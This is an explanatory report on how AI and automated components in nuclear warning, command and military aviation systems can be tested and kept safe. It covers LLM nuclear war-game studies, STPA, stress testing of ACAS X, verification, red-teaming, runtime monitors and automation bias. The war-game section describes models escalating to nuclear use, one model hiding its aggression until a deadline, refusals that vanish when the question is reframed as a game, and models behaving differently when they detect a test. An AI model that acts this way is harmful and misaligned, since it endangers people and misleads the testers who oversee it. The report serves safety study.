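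At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. When a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. The opponent saw the result but was not told it was accidental.

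GPT-5.2's behaviour should worry testers most, because it changed sharply when games had a deadline. Without one, it won none of its four matches against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its appearances. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight matches. Its opponents had naturally expected its earlier restraint to continue. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it had not followed through on a threat. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. A tester who had watched only the first ten turns, or only games without a deadline, would probably have expected restraint too.

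The rules explain part of the violence. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game, so a model that played to win had good reason to escalate and almost none to concede. With only 21 games, the percentages are also imprecise. Gemini's 7 per cent rate of all-out nuclear war, for example, is one case in 14 appearances. Payne acknowledges that the sample is too small for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models may behave differently from the three he tested, all of which now have successors.

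Few studies compare language models with humans. According to Payne, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated US–China crisis. The study also found considerable agreement between the two groups overall, so it doesn't support the simple conclusion that models are reckless and people are not.

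Newer work varies one condition at a time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (August 2026) puts nine models in a dispute over an imaginary resource and changes only the language of the game. It gives the models the same history of earlier moves to isolate the effect of language on the tenth round. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A safety test that asked only the direct question would have recorded refusals that disappear when the wording changes. This game is also biased, because only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them wins immediately. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) covers a wider range of situations, including proliferation and arms control.

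### From games to fielded systems

Payne's games do contain evidence of emergence in the sense used for the patrol boats, because the outcome depended on the pair. These are the results for one crisis, a test of an alliance's credibility:

| Players | Highest level reached | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | 125 (nuclear signalling) | 40 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against Claude | 575 (above the threshold for tactical nuclear use) | 19 turns |
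| Claude against Gemini | 850 (threat of strategic nuclear attack) | 16 turns |

A laboratory that tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have seen 40 turns of restraint and learned little about a crisis with Claude on the other side. But each row is a single game, and teams of agents can behave very differently from one run of the same configuration to the next. Until someone plays each pairing many times, part of the pattern could be chance.

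These games differ from a fielded system in several other ways. The models played national leaders, while the systems now entering service are supposed to advise people who can reject the advice. Such a system may still do harm by making one option look better than it is, but measuring that requires human players. The games also gave both sides a clear written summary of each turn, while a real command system has to work with jammed sensors and late reports. Finally, a model that detects it is in a game may behave differently than it would in a real conflict.

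Armed forces could close some of these gaps by testing the exact software they intend to field, connected as it will be in service, with real officers and hundreds of repetitions. They would still have to invent a stand-in for the opponent's systems, because the designers of those systems keep them secret.

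## Which methods search for emergent behaviour before fielding, and what do they find?

Testers may have to supply an invented opponent or other inputs before they can search for emergent behaviour. Combinatorial testing needs a list of factors. Other methods need a diagram of who controls what, a simulator, a formula for what counts as safe, or a list of faults to cause on purpose. These inputs largely determine what each method can find.

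### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Leveson's method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), is done on paper, so engineers can use it before they have built anything. It treats a system as a set of control loops. In each loop a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues commands, receives feedback and acts on a model of whatever it controls. Leveson writes that accidents often happen because that model doesn't match reality.

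Thomas teaches STPA at MIT as a four-step method (*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, 2025). Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and work out scenarios that could lead to losses.

Suppose a learned classifier receives infrared scenes from a warning satellite, discards the harmless ones and shows the rest to a watch officer. The loss to prevent is a nuclear decision based on a false picture. The control structure includes the classifier, the officer, the commander above her, and the engineers who set how suspicious a scene must look before the classifier shows it. One control action is "discard this scene". Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and all four apply here:

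| How the action goes wrong | What happens in the warning chain |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | Sunlight on a cloud reaches the officer as a possible launch |
| It happens when it should not | The classifier discards a real launch |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A harmless scene disappears only after the officer has alerted the commander |
| It stops too soon | A filter for a known forest fire switches off while the fire is still burning |

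The analysts then ask how each of these could happen without anyone noticing. If the classifier discards a real launch, the officer sees the same empty screen as on a quiet night. Another scenario develops over months. Officers complain about false alarms, so the engineers make the classifier stricter. The alarms become more reliable, and the officers stop looking at the raw data. Although everyone has acted sensibly and no part has failed, nobody notices that the classifier now discards launches with dim motors as well as clouds.

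These scenarios suggest a design change, such as showing the officer how many scenes the classifier has discarded and letting her open them. They also give testers specific situations to stage. But a control diagram can't show which scenes a neural network will discard, so a person still has to think of cases such as dim motors.

Shortly before the US missile defence system was deployed, the Missile Defense Agency used STPA to find out whether its parts could together launch an interceptor by accident. The radars, ships, command software and interceptors came from separate programmes, each with its own safety work. Pereira and colleagues illustrate the analysis with a fictional system because the real control structure is not public.

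In the first example, operators choose when the software should stop treating a tracked object as active: after a time without radar contact, after its predicted impact, or after a confirmed interception. If an operator switches off all three options, old tracks stay active for ever. An accidental "weapons free" order would then prepare the launch station to fire even with nothing in the sky. In another example, a crew tests the system with simulated interceptors. When somebody connects the live ones, the fire-control computer takes a short time to register the change, and a command meant for the simulator could reach a real missile in that interval. This closely resembles the NORAD incident of November 1979, except that analysts can find the sequence of events on paper.

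Pereira and colleagues do not report the number of hazards in the real system. According to later accounts, two analysts found so many flaws in three months that the agency delayed deployment by six months to correct them.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found everything the others found and more. Leveson and Thomas are STPA's leading advocates, but a study of a backup cooling system at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant also found that STPA identified every hazard scenario that several older techniques had. Critics object that such comparisons count causes and usually pit STPA against fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to failed parts and so do badly on interactions. The number of causes found is also a poor measure of danger, because STPA does not estimate how likely any scenario is.

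An analyst can examine every control action only if the diagram is complete, but an agentic system that picks its own tools can create connections missing from the diagram after the analysis is over.

### Automated search: TCAS and ACAS X

A simulator can produce sequences of events that no analyst has listed, and civil aviation has the best-documented example. Airliners carry equipment that detects other aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. TCAS, the version that became widespread in the 1990s, uses hand-written rules. Simulations reported in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) suggest that TCAS makes a mid-air collision about 8 times less likely if one aircraft has it, and about 62 times less likely if both have it and both crews follow its instructions.

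On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, TCAS issued a climb advisory to one crew and a descend advisory to the other. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's earlier instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. TCAS had rules for reversing its advisories when an encounter was going wrong, but no reversal occurred. This flaw became widely known after the collision, and version 7.1 later changed the rules.

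ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, looks up its advice in a large table of costs. A computer calculates the table by starting from a collision and working backwards through the situations that could lead to it. Because nobody wrote its behaviour out as rules, the table raises some of the same problems for testers as a neural network would.

While ACAS X was still under development, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched prototypes for near-collisions, using a method that Lee and others had first published in 2015. Their simulator flies aircraft equipped with ACAS X, and random numbers determine what the pilots do when they have no advice to follow. Running it at random would waste nearly all the effort, because near-collisions are so rare. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to choose the random numbers, and gives each simulated encounter a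 score:

score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T + outcome.

Here p₁ to p_T measure how likely the pilots' behaviour was at each step. The outcome is a large bonus if the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Otherwise it is minus the closest distance between them, which guides the algorithm towards failures. The probability terms matter because almost any system fails if a pilot behaves wildly enough. A near-collision that takes two one-in-twenty manoeuvres has a probability of one in 400, so it scores higher than one that takes three one-in-a-hundred manoeuvres, which has a probability of one in a million.

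Lee and colleagues ran the search from 100 starting positions with two aircraft and 100 with three. They found near-collisions from 18 of the two-aircraft positions and 25 of the three-aircraft positions. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, so these figures are not accident rates. Most of the two-aircraft cases needed several unlucky events to coincide, such as a sharp turn just as the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting.

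One of the three-aircraft failures is a clear example of emergence. ACAS X units agree in pairs on which aircraft will pass above the other. Three aircraft form three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of agreements, and two of these are circular: A above B, B above C and C above A, or the reverse. Each aircraft then receives one message not to climb and another not to descend. In the simulation, all three received the same instruction and closed in on each other without separating vertically, even though every pair had followed the procedure correctly. The developers already knew this could happen, and both the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it.

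The researchers also ran the two systems side by side, looking for encounters in which one failed and the other did not. They searched from 2,700 starting positions for each system's failures, and found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. The TCAS version was 7.1, which has the new reversal rules, but several of its near-collisions still involved reversals. In one, the pilots' reaction time meant that each change of advice took effect after the aircraft had crossed, so obeying it brought them closer together. A weakness of ACAS X was that it warns later to avoid unnecessary alerts, which leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing fast. It was still safer overall, with about 17 per cent fewer near-collisions than TCAS in a separate set of 75 million simulated encounters.

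All aircraft in each simulation carried the same system, so the search could not find failures that occur only when an aircraft with TCAS meets one with ACAS X. Yet Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives. Testing a language model only against copies of itself leaves the same kind of gap.

In flight tests, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters, which also revealed several performance problems. They then flew the system across the United States for nine months and found that they still needed to change the traffic alerts and adjust the software that tracks other aircraft.

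Applying the method to a warning system would require a substitute for distance, perhaps the watch officer's confidence that an attack has begun, and probabilities for what an enemy might do. The aviation researchers based their probabilities on radar records of ordinary flights, and nobody has such records for a nuclear crisis. The search could still find dangerous sequences, but it could not reliably rank them.

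### Proofs about neural networks

A search that finds nothing may have missed something. Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range, however many there are. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and calculates

output = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x).

An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.5. Each term can be as large as 0.5, so adding the two limits shows only that the output is at most 1. But if x is at least 0.5, the second term is zero, and if x is at most 0.5, the first term is zero. The output is therefore at most 0.5 in both cases, which proves the property for infinitely many values of x.

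Many neural networks consist largely of units like these, each either zero or active. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 followed by 90 zeros), so a verifier has to rule out large groups of cases at once.

In 2017 a Stanford team led by Guy Katz used a program called Reluplex to check neural networks from research on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Other researchers had compressed the system's inconveniently large table into 45 networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 numerical settings. Reluplex proved that the networks had some safety properties and found inputs that violated others. Testers could have run millions of examples without proving the properties that held.

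Verifiers have since become much more powerful, and by 2025 they had handled an image classifier with about 138 million settings, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the properties they prove about such classifiers are usually much weaker, typically that no tiny change to one particular picture will alter its label. In the simple million-pixel classifier described earlier, changing every pixel by 0.001 could move the score by at most 10, so a picture that scores −12 is provably safe from such changes, while one that scores −9 is not. The proof covers only that picture and its near-copies.

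The main obstacle to using formal methods is writing down the property to be proved. An ACAS Xu network of this kind receives only five numbers (the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and advises turns, so an engineer can write a rule such as "if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, never report that there is no conflict". Nobody can write a comparable rule in terms of pixels for "this picture contains a missile launcher", because such a rule would make the classifier unnecessary. It is just as hard to define when a language model's summary leaves out nothing important. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends formal methods as an addition to physical tests, and for such components these methods can offer little more than that.

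Most of these proofs also cover only one component. A proof that each aircraft's network gives sensible advice would not reveal the circular agreement among three aircraft. Engineers can model the whole system and prove properties of the model, but Lee and colleagues point out that exhaustive methods struggle with large systems, so people usually simplify the model or verify only part of it. The proof then applies only to the simplified model or the part they verified.

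### Causing faults and playing the enemy

Fault injection and red-teaming can both use the real, assembled system, so they don't depend on a model being accurate. Testers can change a digit in a message, as they could have done at NORAD, and they can also cut links, delay messages or repeat old ones. If a warning system has 20 links and four kinds of fault can affect each, 80 tests cover each fault on its own, which takes less than seven hours at five minutes per test. Covering every pair of faults on different links takes 3,040 tests, or ten and a half days without a break, and covering every group of three takes about eight months.

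The most useful faults to inject into systems with learned components are believable ones. In the headquarters by the strait, testers could make the reconnaissance agent report a launcher that is not there, then count how many of the other agents and officers question it. A program that checks message formats would accept the report because it is correctly formatted. Repeating the test with many false reports would measure how often such errors go unquestioned, which testers could not learn from reading the agents' code.

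US forces routinely test computer security with red teams, which play the enemy. In 2018, GAO reported that testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly every weapon system under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two people gained access to a system within an hour and full control within a day. In another, only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment had been corrected.

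Most of those weaknesses were not emergent. An easily guessed password, for example, is a fault in one part. A red team comes closer to finding emergent behaviour when it attacks the way parts and people work together. It could light harmless fires within the warning satellite's view until the officers demand a stricter classifier, then test whether that classifier misses a dim launch.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, recommends creating places to test different autonomous systems and people together, specifically to look for emergent behaviour. Simulations would cover many combinations, and a regular joint exercise would check the simulations against real equipment. The paper also suggests measuring how quickly an enemy can find new ways to exploit a system and how quickly its owner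 can respond. If a red team finds a new exploit every ten days and the owner needs 30 days to repair and retest the system, about three exploits will be unfixed at any time.

Even an inventive red team has to guess what the other side keeps secret, and it may base its guesses on the same intelligence reports that misled the designers.

### Failures between people and machines

Fault injection and simulation often model the operator as a fixed component that responds after a set delay, as the ACAS X search did with pilots, but real operators change their behaviour as they get to know a machine. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for the resulting failures while a system is still being designed.

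Analysts draw the person and the machine as two cycles of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting, and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point, they ask how often the machine's output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same answer. They also ask whether a small change in the input can change the output greatly, how the machine reports its uncertainty, and how it behaves at the edge of the conditions it was designed for. They ask separately whether the person uses the output as the designer intended.

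Their command-and-control example is set at an invented airport rather than a military headquarters. An aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and an AI system recommends its place in the queue. The researchers took the idea from a real incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed an earlier chance to bring in an aircraft with a fuel emergency. They identify three possible failures when the controller reads the recommendation: it keeps changing, it makes no sense to him, or it takes too long to understand.

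Tracing a failure's consequences shows how it can lead to bad habits. A controller who repeatedly cannot understand the recommendations may start to ignore them all, including the good ones, or accept them without understanding. Tracing the failure's causes shows where to intervene. Suppose a warning display shows "launch" whenever a classifier's score is above 50 per cent. If the score wavers between 48 and 52, the display will flicker, and the officer may learn to disregard it. If the word appears only above 60 and disappears only below 40, the flickering stops, but a real launch that scores 55 will no longer trigger the warning.

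Larwood and colleagues report no trials, so nobody knows yet whether their questions help analysts find more failures. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, similarly analyses three imagined air and missile defence systems. In one, the crew distrusts the AI's advice during a missile attack. This is the opposite of automation bias, and strongly warning crews against one may encourage the other. Paper analysis can identify both dangers, but only trials with real crews can show which is more common.

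### Use on real military systems

Of these methods, STPA and red-teaming have the clearest public record of use on real weapons. But Leveson wrote in 2019 that defence was only starting to use her group's methods, while carmakers already used them widely on automated driving. The ACAS X search and the ACAS Xu proofs come from civil aviation, and the proofs covered research networks, not the table in the accepted standard. The human-machine analyses and Porter's joint test environment are proposals. Classified programmes may have gone further.

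Before a search can begin, someone also has to know that the system contains a learned component. Porter and colleagues report that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked weapons programmes whether they involved AI. None said they did, but the centre's own count was several hundred. Budgets or politics may have influenced the answers, and the definition of AI was in dispute, but a test office that relied on those answers would have had no systems to search.

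### Does the strong claim survive?

The circular agreement among three aircraft is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that nobody can find dangerous emergent behaviour before operation. It is dangerous, it cannot occur with only two aircraft, and a search program produced it in a simulator before ACAS X entered service. The program searched only for aircraft that came too close, not specifically for circular agreements, so it would have found the problem whether or not the developers already knew about it, perhaps from experience with TCAS.

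The strong claim is therefore false as a general rule, but a narrower version remains plausible for behaviour that depends on an enemy's secret software or on how leaders act when they believe missiles are coming. Testers can try a thousand invented opponents and learn something useful if one of them sets off a spiral of alerts, but even if none does, the real opponent still could.

Leveson, who developed one of the search methods, accepts the weak claim, writing that engineers now build systems for which nobody can anticipate all harmful behaviour before operational use. ACAS X is evidence for this, since nine months of flying revealed problems that remained after years of simulation. It was also a favourable case, because its developers knew the physics, had records of normal traffic and could assume that no pilot wanted a collision. They could also test the finished system in the airspace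 where it would operate, whereas a nuclear warning system can be tested this way only in peacetime.

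## Can a system be kept safe when its behaviour cannot be fully predicted?

Engineers who cannot find every dangerous behaviour before deployment can still try to make sure the ones they miss do little harm. Designers of US nuclear warheads have worked this way since the 1970s, because testing could never have shown that the warheads were safe enough.

### Nuclear warheads

A warhead must not produce a nuclear explosion when its aircraft crashes or catches fire. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) limits the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion before anyone sends the signals that enable the weapon. The chance must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident. Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set essentially the same limits in 1968, according to Weaver's *One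 in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories.

If T in the 3/T rule counts accidents instead of years, demonstrating the one-in-a-million limit would take three million crashes and fires without a nuclear explosion. The record of 32 serious accidents rules out only a chance of explosion above about 9 per cent per accident. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, concludes that nobody can "test-in" safety. An accident may combine fire, crushing and stray electricity in any order, and no number of warheads destroyed in tests would cover all the possibilities.

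Early nuclear weapon designs relied on switches that an accident could close. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. In one, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Sandia's engineers later tested burned circuit boards and wires and found that parts meant to block electricity could conduct it.

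The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes the design that followed. A barrier around the parts needed for a nuclear explosion keeps out electricity except through switches called strong links. Each strong link lets electricity through only after receiving one complex pattern of pulses, and locks if it receives any other. The pattern that represents human intent is not stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The barrier also encloses a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails early in an accident.

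Suppose the weak link stops working at 200°C and the strong links hold until 600°C. If they heat up together, a fire will disable the weapon before the strong links fail and open a path for electricity. Engineers therefore try to put the parts side by side. They have to know the two failure temperatures, which they can measure, but they do not have to predict what starts the fire or how hot it gets.

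This argument rests on the design, and it can still be wrong. A typical warhead has two strong links with different patterns, and designers multiply the failure probabilities of separate safety subsystems to reach the required figure. Weaver warns that this multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently, which is harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex. Safety features also had a military drawback, because any switch that blocks an accidental explosion might also block an intended one. The Army resisted an extra switch for this reason in the late 1950s, and by 1990 only half of the stockpile had the new design.

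Leveson attributes the warheads' record to using simple mechanical parts and avoiding software. Weaver suggests that command and control could also use more parts that fail safely. But a warhead has an obvious safe state, which is not exploding, while a warning system can do harm by reporting a false attack or by missing a real one. The barriers in a warhead also cannot prevent an explosion if a president sends the correct signals because of a false warning.

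### Runtime assurance

An aircraft cannot be protected by a passive safeguard, such as a part that melts, so it needs an active one. Runtime assurance provides this through a simple, verified monitor that takes over when a complex component is about to leave a safe range. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot fainted during a hard turn in an F-16. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

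The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. If an aircraft is descending at 200 metres a second, and pulling up slows the descent by 40 metres a second every second, it will lose

200² / (2 × 40) = 500 metres

before it levels out. At 400 metres it has not hit anything, but it is already doomed. The monitor must therefore intervene above 500 metres, with a margin for delays and errors in the measurements.

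The monitor works the same way whether the aircraft is diving because the pilot fainted or because a neural network made a strange choice. Engineers can therefore change the main controller without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues add that people still need some confidence in the main controller, and that real aircraft may behave differently from the model on which the monitor's guarantees depend.

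The US Air Force's X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, is the best-known example of this approach with learned components. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The Air Force had proved the system in the late 1990s and did not change it when installing machine-learning models in 2022.

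In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers could swap agents in minutes, or update one from flight data and fly it again within hours. An official credited this speed to the safety trips. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran one of the two programmes, reported that the first flights also differed in some ways from simulation (*ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023).

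By September 2023 that programme had made 21 flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes mock dogfights in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that the two pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over.

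The 21 flights without a pilot takeover are weak evidence about the AI. An AI that needed a takeover on one flight in seven, on average, could still have flown 21 times without one. The software also kept changing, which weakens the evidence further. The flights were safe mainly because of the safety trips, the pilots and the careful choice of what to attempt.

Newer monitors interrupt less. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62A that blends two commands:

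command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery manoeuvre.

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. λ rises towards 1 as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the monitor kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, g-force and position, even when the pilot tried to exceed them. These tests used a human pilot, so they do not show how well the monitor would work with an AI pilot.

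The aircraft's tasks have also become harder. In April 2026, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agant was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a switch that returns control to the pilot. The programme manager said that many hard questions remained about whether combat AI could be trusted in war. Safety trips cannot resolve those questions, because an aircraft can stay within all 200 limits while it intercepts an airliner.

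### Is there a safe fallback for advice?

A monitor needs something to measure and a safe action to take. On an aircraft, it can measure altitude and switch to level flight, which is usually safe for a while. No instrument measures whether a summary of a crisis is true. If a monitor blocks a doubtful summary, the commander may miss a real attack, and if it lets the summary through, she may respond to a false one. Giving her the raw data instead is safe only if her staff still have the skill and time to read it.

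Monitors can still limit what an advisory system does. In the headquarters by the strait, a simple program could block the movement of strike aircraft or fuel towards the rival's nuclear bases until two officers approved it. This would interrupt the feedback loop between the planning agents, whichever agent had started it. Another program could prevent agents from deleting the original sensor reports. Richard and colleagues include such executable constraints among the narrower claims that testers may be able to support for agentic systems. However, these constraints restrict only actions, and a misleading briefing can cause harm without any forbidden action.

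### Two kinds of sensor

Nobody can directly check whether a warning is true, so armed forces compare independent sources. The United States tries to confirm a missile attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the missiles soon after launch, and ground radars detect them later, once they rise above the horizon. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm in the satellites, and a radar echo from the Moon can cause one in the radars, but neither affects both kinds of sensor.

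Suppose each channel wrongly reports an attack in one case out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in

0.001 × 0.001 = one case in a million.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's errors have a cause that affects both, such as a faulty shared computer or test data sent to the wrong place. The chance of a joint error is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

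or about one case in 20,000. A small common cause has made joint errors about 50 times as frequent. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared 5 per cent would fool it too. Engineers would do better to find and remove what the channels share.

Requiring two confirmations increases the chance of missing a real attack. If each channel misses one real attack in 100, a rule that both must agree will miss about two in 100. The rule also takes up time, since the radars see the attack later than the satellites do.

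Learned components could give channels that are now separate a common cause of failure. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force reject false missile tracks. She also reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans a tool to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. Such tools may well reduce false alarms. But if one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, the two sensors no longer provide independent evidence.

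### Do different designers make different mistakes?

Having separate teams build separate programs is an obvious remedy, but those programs can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two American universities had written independently from the same specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million test cases. The programs were good individually, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two failed together, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. In a few cases, as many as eight failed at once.

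The students had not copied each other, but some cases were harder than others, and different students misunderstood them in similar ways. Separate versions may still be useful, since most failures affected only one program, but having different people write the programs doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often they will fail together.

Language models seem to have the same problem. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four possible answers, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models tested are now old, but this trend makes one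 leading model a less reliable check on another.

### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

People are the other common check on a machine. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

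The computer reported the launch of an American missile and rated the report's reliability as high. It then reported four more launches. Petrov had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

He later gave several reasons. An American first strike would presumably involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. The specialists who checked the satellite's pictures saw no missiles, and ground radars did not confirm an attack, though missiles from America would not have reached their field of view yet. Petrov said afterwards that he had thought the odds were about even that the alarm was real.

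The satellites viewed the American missile fields from a low angle so that a rocket's flame would stand out against dark space. That night the Sun, a satellite and high clouds lined up so that reflected sunlight looked like rocket flames. Engineers later reduced the problem by comparing the data with those from a satellite in a different orbit. Longer trials would have found the problem with the Moon at Thule, and might have found this one, but only if they had included the few nights when the Sun, satellite and clouds lined up this way.

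Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they say, as they often do, that he prevented a nuclear war. He could not order a launch, and his superiors would have looked for other evidence. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that nobody could have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system. But if Petrov had confirmed the warning, it would have reached leaders who already feared an attack, and they would have had very little time to decide.

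Petrov was also unusually well placed to doubt the computer. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he thought some of his colleagues would have passed the warning up the chain of command. An officer who had seen a learned classifier give correct answers for five years would have had much less reason to distrust it.

### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Experiments on automation bias suggest that operators can't be relied on to be as sceptical as Petrov. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some students in a simple flight simulator an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When it made a wrong recommendation, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them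 contradicted it.

More recent work uses military tasks. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in images and decide whether to fire. The volunteers answered, heard an AI agent's opinion and could then change their minds. The opinions were random, yet when the agent disagreed, people reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. A common suggestion for reducing automation bias is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's, but that was not enough here.

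Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If officers behave similarly, a short introductory course might make them worse at catching the AI's errors. But neither study tested trained crews under the pressure of a real attack. Professionals may do better, or they may do worse because they are more tired.

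The check gets weaker when one person reviews many outputs. Suppose an officer approves 480 outputs in an eight-hour watch, or one a minute, and one in 1,000 is wrong. She will see an error about once every two watches, after hundreds of correct outputs. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching pictures for an object missed about 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. If the officer also misses 30 per cent of the errors, her review reduces the error rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,300. That is useful, but much less than the reduction to one in a million expected if she independently missed only one error in 1,000.

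Because real weapons are rare, airports insert false images of them into the X-rays that their staff inspect. A headquarters could likewise insert faulty supply plans among those its staff review. Inserting false attacks into a live warning system would be much more dangerous, as NORAD found in 1979 when test data caused a false alarm.

A person reviewing the actions of agents may also not know what she is approving. Richard and colleagues add that she has more to supervise when agents delegate to each other, and conclude that having an operator present does not by itself establish human oversight. A law that requires a human decision therefore establishes who is responsible, but does not ensure that this person can catch a mistake.

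There are already signs of this danger in conventional war. Agahi warns about AI-generated assessments whose underlying intelligence nobody has checked adequately, and cites the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. One strike cannot show how often reviewers fail, or whether they would have done better without AI.

People are most useful as a check when they have other evidence and permission to disagree, as Petrov and the NORAD officers did. An officer who sees only the machine's summary shares its errors, so adding her to the chain helps little more than adding another copy of the same model.

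### Fielding in stages

Armed forces can also limit harm by giving a system influence gradually. They might first run a warning classifier beside the existing system without showing its output to the watch officers, while engineers compared the two every day. If the results were good, one watch could see the classifier's advice while the others worked without it, and the whole centre would use it only later. At each stage the old system would have to stay in working order, with people who still knew how to use it.

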